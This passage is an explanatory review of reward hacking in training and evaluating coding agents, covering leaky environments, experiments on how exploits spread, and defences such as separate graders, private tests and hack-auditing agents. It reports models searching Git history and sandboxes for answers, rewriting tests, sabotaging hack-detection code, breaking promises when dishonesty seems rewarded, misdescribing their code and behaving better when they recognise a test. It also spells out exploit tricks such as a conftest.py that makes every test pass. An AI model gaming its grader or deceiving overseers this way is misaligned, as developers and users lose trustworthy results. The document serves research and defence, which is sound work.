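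If one environment in ten leaks and each search reduces the reward by 0.02, searching raises the expected reward whenever honest work would pass less than 80% of the time. It adds 0.05 on a task with a 30% chance of honest success and loses 0.015 on one with a 95% chance. Training on this mixture would favour a policy that searches when a task looks hard. The policy would search clean repositories too, because it can't recognise them in advance.

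If the developer then removed every leak, each search would simply lose 0.02. Further training would discourage the habit, but only weakly.

### Searches in sealed repositories

While selecting hard tasks for a training collection, Gui noticed models searching for finished fixes, and then tested how far they would go when there was nothing to find. The test used 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later commits, deleted the unreferenced Git objects, blocked the network and gave each agent read-only access to the code. Eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families attempted each task three times, as did Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline.

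Nearly all of the eight models searched for the answer anyway. Both MiniMax models did so on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. The only pattern recorded for Kimi K2.7 on those ten tasks was the ambiguous search of installed packages during a build repair. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern on the same task and none on the other 19 tasks.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a fault in how Linux unloads a network module. It reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at an old commit and that the fix might still be in the repository. It checked the remote branch, looked for unreachable Git objects, tried to contact kernel.org and searched the disk for another copy of the source. When all of that failed, it started on the task.

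More models generally searched for the grader on harder tasks. No model did so on two tasks, which asked for a corrected email address in a copyright notice and an extra entry in a file-format description. Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between runs. This measure is imperfect because the reward doesn't vary on a task that a model always fails, just as it doesn't on one that a model always passes. The results also combine each model's three runs on a task, so they don't show how many individual runs included a search.

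Gui calls the behaviour a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answer. The pattern fits this explanation, since a policy trained on a mixture of leaky and clean environments should search mostly when it is stuck. But Gui did not train any models and had no access to the environments in which these models were trained. Gui inferred the explanation from models that were already trained, and other explanations are possible.

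The models may have learned to look for an upstream patch from human work, since engineers do the same when they are stuck. They may also have read about leaky benchmarks, as the DeepSeek model's reasoning suggests. Read-only access could have encouraged searching, because the agents couldn't try out a repair. The models also may not have thought that looking was forbidden, since attempts became much rarer when Ludwig and colleagues named the forbidden sources.

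Claude's restraint seems to show that capable models need not behave this way. Gui goes further and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem reported in earlier ones. That is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, retrieved the finished repair in most runs. The routes to the answer worked in Cursor's audit and were closed in Gui's tests, but this doesn't seem to explain the different results, because Opus never tried the routes in Gui's tests and so had no evidence that they were closed. The instructions, tools and tasks evidently have a large effect on how often a model looks for the answer, so it is risky to infer a model's training from its behaviour in one set-up.

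### How an exploit gets started

Training experiments give better evidence about causes, and they show that the first step can fail. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a puzzle in which they must combine several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can rewrite both files, so it can also pass by changing the target or making the test always return true. Training rewarded passing the test. The researchers separately checked each expression against the original puzzle but did not use the result in training.

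They trained eight small models this way, and only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at arithmetic, although the loophole stayed open throughout.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 example solutions by o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models rarely cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several soon learned to. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated without this fine-tuning, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, its cheating rate stayed near zero. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, resisted learning to cheat even when the cheating examples were included.

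Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model tries. In a run of 20,000 attempts, an exploit with a one-in-100,000 chance per attempt has an 18% chance of occurring at least once. If a few examples raise the chance per attempt to one in 1,000, the exploit will occur about 20 times, and training can reinforce it each time.

An agent often needs no such examples to exploit a leak, because it can come across the repair while reading the log. In the run by Liu and colleagues, almost from the start, the agent reached commits later than the old one in some attempts, so there was plenty for training to reinforce. Rewriting a test is a more unusual step, and a model may never try it without examples.

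*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes experiments in which the training environment did leak information about the grader. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed grader. The problem descriptions contained hints, written as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. The group tried many versions of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

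Even the slow rise in apparent hacks overstates what the models learned, because some of those hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed. EleutherAI's result is therefore evidence against the idea that models will soon exploit any visible clue to the grader. It is weaker evidence about large agents trained for much longer, or about leaks that take no deduction to use, such as an open answer file.

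### From one exploit to others

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether their trained models had learned only a specific exploit or a wider tendency to cheat. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model judged which of the programs that passed the visible tests used a cheat. The share that did rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

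The models mostly used a different method from the one they learned. In the number puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overwrote the test, but on HumanEval the trained models copied answers from the visible tests into their programs. That suggests a general tendency to pass tests by any available means.

The measure counts only programs that passed, so if training on puzzles made a model worse at honest programming, its share of cheats would rise even if it cheated no more often. That could hardly explain the whole increase, because the number of honest passes would have to fall by about 95% to raise the share from 3% to 38% with no extra cheating.

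EleutherAI tested transfer more directly by fine-tuning models on 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and testing them on the other 13. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen less than 5%. Both models had learned to find new kinds of exploit, but only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to use them unasked.

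Neither study shows a model searching where nothing leaks, because the HumanEval problems came with visible tests and EleutherAI's problems contained flaws and hints. The studies support a narrower version of the third step, in which a model that has exploited one grader becomes more likely to exploit another when it can. Vaid's experiments suggest that weight changes may not be the only cause of this transfer, since agents that had only seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely to cheat on a new problem.

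### Does reward hacking lead to wider misconduct?

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), the best-known training experiment in this area, examines a different kind of generalization. The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about several exploits, in one version through synthetic documents describing them. They then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training and knew to be exploitable. One exploit ended the program before the tests could fail, and another returned an object that counted as equal to anything.

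As the model learned to use the exploits, its behaviour got worse on every measure of misalignment the team used. It pretended to accept its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

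These exploits interfered with the grader and did not require the environments to leak an answer. The model knew about them from documents or instructions. The study shows that rewarding exploits can have consequences well beyond coding, but it does not compare environments with and without leaks.

Later work has not always reproduced the wider misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models that had not been told exploits existed learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone and showed no broader misalignment. The post also discusses a reproduction by AISI, the British government's AI security institute, that found some misalignment, mostly in two tests and with large differences between repeated runs. The post describes the RL-only environments as more varied than AISI's but probably less realistic than Anthropic's. Reward hacking can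 evidently spread into other misconduct, but the published experiments don't establish how often it does in ordinary training.

Anthropic tested a way to prevent the spread, called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. This reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases. The exploits and rewards were the same with or without the permission, so they can't fully explain the wider misconduct. How the model interpreted the exploit must also have mattered. A model that learns to break rules for reward has learned something that applies to more tasks than a model that learns it may use a loophole in one exercise.

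Khalifa and colleagues tried the same idea on the number puzzle. When they told the model to exploit the loophole during training and removed that instruction for the test, cheating almost disappeared. The method initially reduced honest performance, which only partly recovered.

A model can also become more inclined to hack when every answer in its training data is honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to hack coding problems, discarded the solutions that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without the original prompt. The model hacked more often after this training because it had also learned from the reasoning that preceded the correct solutions, which dwelt on tests and ways to get round them.

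Azarbal and colleagues' result matters for hardened environments because an agent there may search for the fix, find nothing and then solve the task honestly. Fine-tuning on such an episode trains the model to imitate all of it, including the search. Reinforcement learning with Golubev and colleagues' scoring method would reinforce a fruitless search on average only if attempts with a search succeeded more often than attempts without one. The result therefore applies most directly when developers train one model on another's successful transcripts. A search habit learned in leaky environments could pass to the new model that way, even if the new model never trained in one.

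### A stray hint about reward

The fourth step concerns what a model believes about its grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post by researchers who studied an OpenAI o3 training run, describes a very small test of this belief. The model had to output a number, and a stray field in the prompt hinted that an odd number would earn reward, contrary to the direct instruction. The researchers compared three versions of the model: an early and a late one from capabilities training, and the released o3, which had also had safety training.

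The late version followed the hint most often, across different wordings of the instructions. It also did so when the field had a name such as "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply obeying any unexplained field. When the researchers encoded the hint in an obscure programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the late version decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

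Telling the model that using the hint would be misaligned reduced the behaviour without stopping it. So did a warning that people would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some runs, the model concluded that the warning was a bluff and that nobody would read so much data.

The model could still have misunderstood what the user wanted, since a visible reward for odd numbers might look like part of the task. Increasingly explicit instructions make that less plausible but can't rule it out, because the late model often treated the instructions as something to interpret. The test also leaks grading information to the model, however faintly, so it doesn't show what the model does when nothing leaks.

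### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to change the model's beliefs instead of putting a hint in its context. The training data consisted of invented news articles, textbook passages and research papers that all presented some claim as fact, such as that coding graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over ordinary loops. During the test, the model saw only a normal task.

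A shift towards comprehensions would not prove much by itself, because the documents might simply have put comprehensions on the model's mind, or led it to think that users like them. The researchers therefore made two copies of the model. For one, the documents said that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and that the developer prefers the opposite. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. The grader gap is the difference between the copies in how often they produce $f$:

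$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G$ and $D$ stand for the grader and the developer, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If both copies use them in 70% of programs, the gap is zero, so a model that uses comprehensions whatever the grader prefers does not count as reward-seeking. A model that follows the developer's preference gets a negative gap. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and the user, and between the grader and an invented European law.

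They applied the method to several versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The model had become more sensitive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

The honesty test has higher stakes. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. Højmark and colleagues report how often it broke the promise:

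| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would benefit it, and far less honest when it believed dishonesty would. A developer who tested only the first case would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model faces consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

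This is the best evidence for the fourth step, because the model's belief came from its weights and the task contained no hint. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and the fine-tuning itself could have made the model reason about graders unusually often. A reader responding to Højmark and colleagues also objected that company leaders with strong views about loops are an odd authority, and that a model might reasonably ignore them. This objection applies less to the promise test, where the documents said OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty.

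Two checks suggest that the method measures something real. The researchers trained one model to favour the user, one to favour the grader and one to favour the developer, and on short programming tasks the gap correctly showed which one each model favoured. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The average gap was 33 points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. The gap changed far less in a Kimi K2.5 model trained the same way, which Redwood had already judged to have learned the hacking less thoroughly.

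The Redwood comparison comes closer than the o3 run to testing the link between exploits and beliefs, because both versions of gpt-oss-120b started from the same model. It suggests that learning to hack can make a model more responsive to what it thinks graders want. The ordinary version's 33 points also show that a released, safety-trained model can favour what it thinks graders want without extra training in hacking.

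### Grader awareness during training

A model may represent its grader, in words or internally, without acting on that representation, which is called grader awareness. Anthropic has measured it while training Claude. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for the later Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

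Those findings fit the o3 results but don't measure the same thing. An agent might notice that a program will check its work and still do what the user wants. The Fable 5 result is more worrying because the internal representation influenced what the model did. Neither figure is reported separately for environments that leak and those that don't.

Researchers also disagree about an aware model's motives. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly try to please the grader without an ulterior motive. In the comments on the toy environment, its author objects that nobody can yet tell. The training version of o3 reasoned so much about the test's purpose and what its developers wanted it to think that its reasoning could support almost any interpretation. The author also doubts that safety training fully removed the tendency, because the released o3 still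 hacked rewards and its better behaviour came partly from recognising alignment tests.

### Leaks or graded training in general?

A model could learn to take graders into account without seeing a leak, as Christiano's argument predicts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* offers some support. It compared four pairs of open models, where one model in each pair had received extra reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, that model exploited faulty task specifications more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The increase was smallest in a pair where the model without the extra training had already learned from other models' reasoning.

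The increase averaged 301% in coding tests and 43% in other tests. In one coding test, the agent had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The agent could read the scoring program, which checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was not in any of the four pairs, read the program and invented a summary of a missing article.

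The paper gives two possible reasons why the exploitation is concentrated in coding. The models may have exploited coding environments during training, or they may have generalised from honest reasoning. Only the first explanation would involve flawed environments. Some of the models trained without reinforcement learning also lacked the skill to exploit the harder tests, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. The comparison makes it likely that reinforcement learning increases exploitation, but it can't show which property of the training is responsible.

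The o3 run has the same limitation. In one of its transcripts, the agent's sandbox contained a grader file, so at least one of its environments leaked. Its rising grader gap could come from such leaks, from graders that rewarded the wrong thing, or just from a lot of graded practice.

Results from small models suggest that graded training alone is not enough to teach a model to look for the grader. Six of the eight models in the number puzzle never learned the exploit from reinforcement learning alone, and EleutherAI's Qwen models barely did. But these were short runs with a few exploitable flaws, and the reward usually favoured solving the task. A large agent trained in thousands of environments gets many more chances to learn what graders have in common.

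The two explanations may apply to different behaviours. A specific habit such as searching for later commits should depend heavily on leaks, because training rewards the search only if it sometimes finds something. Liu and colleagues' run shows how fast such a habit can grow. Thinking about what a grader probably accepts can raise a model's reward without a leak, since any imperfect grader rewards a good guess. Gui's explanation is therefore plausible but unproved for the Git searches, while the o3 results could have arisen without leaks.

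### How often the newest models cheat

In AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, agents had to find hidden strings in simulated systems by an intended route, under clear rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat and that the models did not reliably admit it. The Decoder's *every frontier ai model tested by britains safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

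In early December 2026, news reports announced that the latest models cheat far less. They included *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), in TechRadar, and *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), with a Chinese headline meaning that cheating on complex tasks has fallen sharply, to below 5%. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. 何 calls the test the "Reward Hacking Benchmark", but it is unrelated to Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

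Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios used 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The rates below come from Gray Swan's page, except those for the two Claude models, which come from 何, and the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which comes from Faisal.

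| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These numbers don't fully support the headline about a sharp fall, because they mostly compare different companies' models at about the same time instead of following one company's models from version to version. The test also covers behavior that doesn't involve graders. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model could avoid that serious failure and still search for hidden tests.

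Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the models probably hadn't trained on them, but a model can still recognise that it is in a test. peralice (2026) examined this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using environments that deliberately offer a chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs there and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though Gray Swan found the same rate for both.

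In one environment, peralice added a line stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. In the post, peralice calls the findings tentative and reports only one environment and one change of wording, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work.

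If the result holds up, a low rate in a recognisable test may partly reflect what the model expects the tester to reward. The o3 version that kept its promises when it thought honesty would be rewarded would have done well in such a test too. peralice also read the runs that the automatic judge had marked as cheating, and found that Fable 5.2's code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. The judge had at first seemed to be wrong, because the descriptions sounded honest.

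## How can grading information be kept out, and what does that cost?

A builder would normally start with the grader, because one weakness there can expose every task. The next steps are to clean up the files around each task and decide how much feedback to return. In the library task, the usual measures would work like this:

| Measure | What it prevents | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
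| Run the grader elsewhere, after the agent has finished | Opening the answer key or changing the clock | Use answers left in its own workspace |
| Score on private tests and show only public ones | Copying the answers that count | Guess what the private tests check |
| Restore the test files before scoring | Passing by editing a test | Read the test, or add a file that changes how it runs |
| Remove later history, caches and metadata | Finding the library's own repair on the machine | Download the repair or remember it |
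| Close the network | Downloading the repair | Remember it |
| Return coarser results | Reading the expected answer in an error message | Learn from repeated passes and failures |

### Moving the grader

The builder can shut down the agent's machine, copy the agent's work to a new one and grade it there. The agent then can't read the scoring script or the key while it works. But grading still involves running the agent's code, so the code's output should be compared with the key outside the machine that runs the code. In the library task, a trusted program could send the function one date at a time and check each reply against a key that the function can't reach. In Houlamy and colleagues' tests, no attack got through this kind of separation.

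Withholding grading information does little to hinder honest agents, since a programmer seldom needs the scoring script. The difficulty is mainly in the engineering. A code change is easy to copy to a new machine for grading, but if the task is to configure a server, the result is the state of the whole machine, which is harder to copy. An honest solution may also fail because the new machine lacks a package that the agent had installed on the original.

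Separating an agent from its grader is harder after the benchmark has been built. Wang and colleagues, who built the auditing agent BenchJack, had a coding agent patch the benchmarks that BenchJack had exploited, then ran the audit again. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones. Only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues explain that changing the surrounding code doesn't separate an agent from a grader that shares its environment.

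On the four benchmarks that held up best, Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of patching and attacking three times. The exploitable share fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and BenchJack found no further exploits on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop use. SWE-bench Pro was also among the four. The audit had listed a shared environment as one of its major flaws, so patching can apparently improve some designs of this kind.

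### Public and private tests

Hiding every test would stop an agent from copying expected answers, but honest agents also use tests, and their performance fell in *ImpossibleBench* when the tests were hidden. A common compromise is to split the tests into public and private sets. The agent can see the public tests and their results, while the private tests help decide the reward and their results never enter the agent's context.

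Gehring and colleagues (2024) used this design in *RLEF*, an early system for training language models on feedback from running code. The model wrote a program for a contest problem, received its results on the public tests and could revise it over a few turns. The final program also had to pass the private tests, so copying expected outputs from the feedback was not enough. *COBALT* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the tests in the same way.

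The number of private tests matters. Suppose honest attempts at the library task earn the reward 40% of the time. A function that special-cases the public dates and answers yes to all others would pass two private tests 42% of the time, so training would slightly favour it over honest attempts. With three private tests, its pass rate drops to 27%. A function that gets one date in ten wrong is harder to discourage, because its pass rate stays above 40% until there are nine private tests.

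Many repository tasks don't have enough tests to divide. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro, describes a task from the software project flipt in which the agent had to add a cache, a temporary store for data. The tests covered only error cases, so a program could pass with a cache that saved nothing and always reported that it had found nothing. The engineers who revised the benchmark discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired only one, by adding one check.

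A private test set also stays private only within an episode. Its results affect the weights through the reward, so a policy trained on the same task many times may gradually learn what passes the tests. New tasks reduce this risk, but someone has to build and check them.

### Restoring files and removing leftovers

Before scoring, the SWE-bench software restores every file that the developers' test patch changed. An agent therefore gains nothing by editing those files, but it can still add new ones. Wang and colleagues exploited this with a nine-line file called `conftest.py`, which the Python test program pytest loads automatically. The file made pytest report every test as passed. The software left it in place because it was not on the list of files to restore.

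A safer method is to start from a clean copy of the project and accept changes only to files relevant to the task. This can reject honest work, for example when a new feature needs its own configuration file. Restoring files also doesn't hide their contents, so an agent can still special-case the tests, as happened with the read-only tests in *ImpossibleBench*.

Removing stored solutions takes more work because the builder has usually created some of them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, explains that building a project with the reference solution applied can leave traces of that solution. Xiaomi deletes build logs, grader output, leftover patches and files compiled from the project. It also clears caches that might contain the solution, including those outside the repository.

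Xiaomi removes later commits and the references to them but keeps the earlier history, which an agent may need to understand the code. Cursor's closed-history test was stricter, replacing the whole history with a single commit. An agent in that test could not look up why someone had written an old rule, so scores may have fallen partly because the agent lost useful background.

Deleting all caches to prevent leaks may also leave the agent unable to compile the project without a network, so Xiaomi keeps the outside libraries needed for rebuilding. Gui provided very few installed packages and no system source code, and let agents read files but not change them. This left few places where an agent could find the answer, but the task differs from a programmer's work because the agent can't edit code or test a repair.

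### Closing the network

Removing grading information from the machine isn't enough if the agent can download it, as Xiaomi's early runs showed. One agent, assigned to repair the way pytest loads files on Windows, installed a newer release of pytest and read the repaired source. Another, working on the plotting library Matplotlib, copied the latest version of the project from the internet. Xiaomi now isolates each container from the network, which blocks both methods.

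If the network is closed, the builder must supply everything an honest agent would download, and the agent gets no practice in finding documentation. A fall in scores after closing the network doesn't by itself measure these drawbacks. The drop in Scale AI's tests, which NIST cites, came from models that had been looking up answers. Ludwig and colleagues' results suggest that losing documentation mattered little for their repairs, though it could matter more for tasks that use an unfamiliar library.

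Closing a route also doesn't stop an agent from looking for another. Some of the agents in Gui's sealed environment inspected the network settings and the sandbox's boundaries, including a folder meant for passwords and other secrets. The sandbox contained them, but Gui warns that similar searches on a developer's own computer could reach credentials and unrelated projects.

### Limiting what the grader returns

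If the agent can submit several times, the builder can make each result less detailed or limit the number of submissions. A limit alone may not help much, because ten scores, each out of 20, can carry more than twice as much information as the library key. A pass-or-fail result reveals much less, though the agent can still use it to settle a single doubt, such as whether it has the Easter Monday rule right.

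A bare pass or fail also gives an honest agent very little help in finding a mistake. The public tests can provide that help without revealing the answers used for grading, so dividing the tests into public and hidden sets usually works better than making all feedback vague.

### Xiaomi's hack agent

Cleaning rules cover only the leaks that developers have thought of. To find others, Xiaomi gave the prepared environments to a "hack agent" and showed it exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from an installed copy of the project. The agent checked for these exploits and searched for new ones. It found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their clean-up did not cover.

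The developers closed those routes and ran the agent again. They repeated this for several rounds, until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

The final result still depends on how well the hack agent searched. A policy in training gets many more chances, since each training step for MiMo-V2.6 used about 25,000 attempts, so Xiaomi kept auditing attempts during training. For many coding tasks, a second model compared the attempts at the same task. If it confirmed that one had relied on a leaked answer, the system set that attempt's reward to zero.

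Suppose eight of 16 attempts pass, and four of those eight copied a leaked repair. The basic advantage in this system is the reward minus the group average. Without the correction, the average is 0.5 and every passing attempt gets +0.5. With it, the average is 0.25, so each honest pass gets +0.75 and each copied one gets −0.25. (A further adjustment then favours passing solutions of higher quality.)

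*MiMo-V2.6* reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout both models' training. In a batch of 25,000 attempts, just under 2% would be nearly 500. The figure leaves out any hacks that the second model missed. It also doesn't show how much the clean-up helped, because Xiaomi had told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions and had earlier trained the models on examples of correcting their own attempts to cheat.

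Xiaomi spent about $330,000 on grading, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million it spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model. That covered judging the quality of honest solutions as well as catching hacks.

### The tasks Xiaomi released

Xiaomi also published some environments for other developers to use. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of these environments leaked grading information through their Git logs. The post links to an investigation by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking support for their own auditing project, so they have an interest in drawing attention to such flaws. But Zarov and colleagues separately found reference implementations on a Git branch in Xiaomi's open coding environment.

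This finding and the hack agent's result need not conflict, because they concern different collections. The hack agent examined the environments that Xiaomi had prepared for training MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The published collection contains about 7,000 tasks, roughly 3,000 of them software tasks. Xiaomi used the software tasks to train a much smaller model with 9 billion parameters. If the two-thirds figure refers to the software tasks, about 2,000 of them leaked grading information.

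Both findings can therefore be true. *MiMo-V2.6* describes the published environments as high quality but doesn't say that they went through the same clean-up. Xiaomi may have selected tasks that hadn't been cleaned, or restored the history when it packaged them. If the published tasks are unchanged copies of ones that the hack agent had passed, the findings conflict, and the agent missed a very simple leak. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

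The answer matters to anyone who trains on the collection. After reinforcement learning on the software tasks, the small model's score rose from 61.1% to 66.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 51.6% to 59.9% on Xiaomi's own coding test. Xiaomi's test draws on the same kinds of tasks as the training set, so if it had the same leak, part of the larger gain could come from looking up answers. Xiaomi gives the rate of confirmed hacks for its two large models but not for this one. Liu and colleagues' model, which was about the same size, quickly learned to use a leak of this kind.

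### Fixing tasks one at a time

BenchJack found that most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A builder can remove a flaw that affects every task by redesigning the grader once. Flaws in single tasks take longer to fix because each needs its own repair.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 exploitable environments from popular open benchmarks for command-line agents. It includes 3,632 records of exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 2,352 records of legitimate solutions. The exploits relied on details of individual tasks rather than on the shared grading software, which makes them harder to patch.

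These numbers don't show how often the models cheat, because the exploit records came from agents whose prompts had encouraged them to hack (*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, 2026). Bercovich and colleagues also included only environments that they had found to be exploitable, so the figure of 331 doesn't show how common such environments are. The collection is more useful for testing a defence or a detector. A language model that looked for exploits in the records scored 0.97 with the agents' reasoning and 0.92 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

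A large collection of environments can need many repairs. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training Avalon-M1, but more faults emerged once the models began to pursue the reward. By the end of the run, the team had made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, as well as changes to the sandbox and other shared software. Not all the faults were leaks. Some problems in the open collection R2E-Gym had no task description, and 982 tasks in another collection lacked programs they needed.

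### When hidden tests demand unstated details

Hiding tests causes a less obvious problem when the task description is vague. Suppose the description of the library task doesn't name the function. One agent calls it `is_open`, another `open_on` and a third `library_open`. All three may give the right answer for every date, but only the first passes because the private tests call `is_open`. A programmer who could read the tests would see which name to use.

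Hiding the expected function name can penalize correct work during training. If ten attempts all produce correct functions but only three use the expected name, training reinforces those three and discourages the other seven, so the policy learns to guess the name. If no attempt guesses it, the policy learns nothing from the task.

A policy could also learn to hedge by defining the same function under every likely name, which would make the code worse but raise its chance of passing. Xiaomi saw similar behaviour in models trained without the second model that judged quality. These models increasingly exposed more functions than the task required, added code for compatibility problems that might not exist, and suppressed errors. Xiaomi attributes this to pressure to pass the tests. It did not test whether vague descriptions were responsible, but hidden tests with unstated requirements would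 reward these habits.

The problem appears to be common. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of language models to look for tests that require more than the description states.

| Benchmark | Tasks flagged | Mild cases | Significant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 117 of 500 (23%) | 78 | 39 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 258 of 731 (35%) | 143 | 115 |

People had already screened the Verified tasks to exclude problems like this. The rates are estimates, because the judges agreed only moderately well and may have flagged details that a good programmer would infer from the surrounding code. The judges also missed some cases. The researchers already knew that 75 of the Pro tasks were faulty in this way, and we can infer from the figures that the judges flagged 57 of them.

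Writing stricter tests can make the problem worse. *TestJack* looked for requirements that the official tests did not check and that the reference solution met but agents' programs did not. In 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, at least one such requirement was missing from the description, and most of the models that had passed the task did not meet it. If a builder turned these unstated requirements into private tests to catch careless work, the tests would also fail agents that had done everything the description asked.

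### Repairing the description

When a test checks for a detail missing from the task description, the builder can loosen the test or add the detail to the description. Xiaomi revises or removes such tests. To find them, it has a coding agent attempt each task four times, then gives an auditing agent all four attempts, the description, the tests and the reference solution. The auditor decides for itself whether each attempt is correct. If it approves an attempt that failed the tests, the tests may be too strict, and if it rejects one that passed, they may be too weak.

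*SWE-Bench Pro V2* mostly repaired the task descriptions. Most of a group of 119 repairs were short additions stating details the tests already enforced, such as an exact value, a piece of text, the order of results or the form of a function. These additions put grading information where every agent can see it, but they reveal little about the solution when the detail is arbitrary. For example, telling an agent to name its function `is_open` doesn't help it work out the library's opening hours.

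The additions can also reveal too much. During the same revision, the engineers found instructions that led the agent through the reference solution file by file or repeated expected values from the tests. They repaired 18 tasks with such leaks and discarded four. Xiaomi faces the same difficulty when a pull request has no adequate issue, because a language model then writes the task description from the reference solution. Xiaomi tells the model to leave out implementation details that could reveal the answer, but the model has to judge which details the tests will require.

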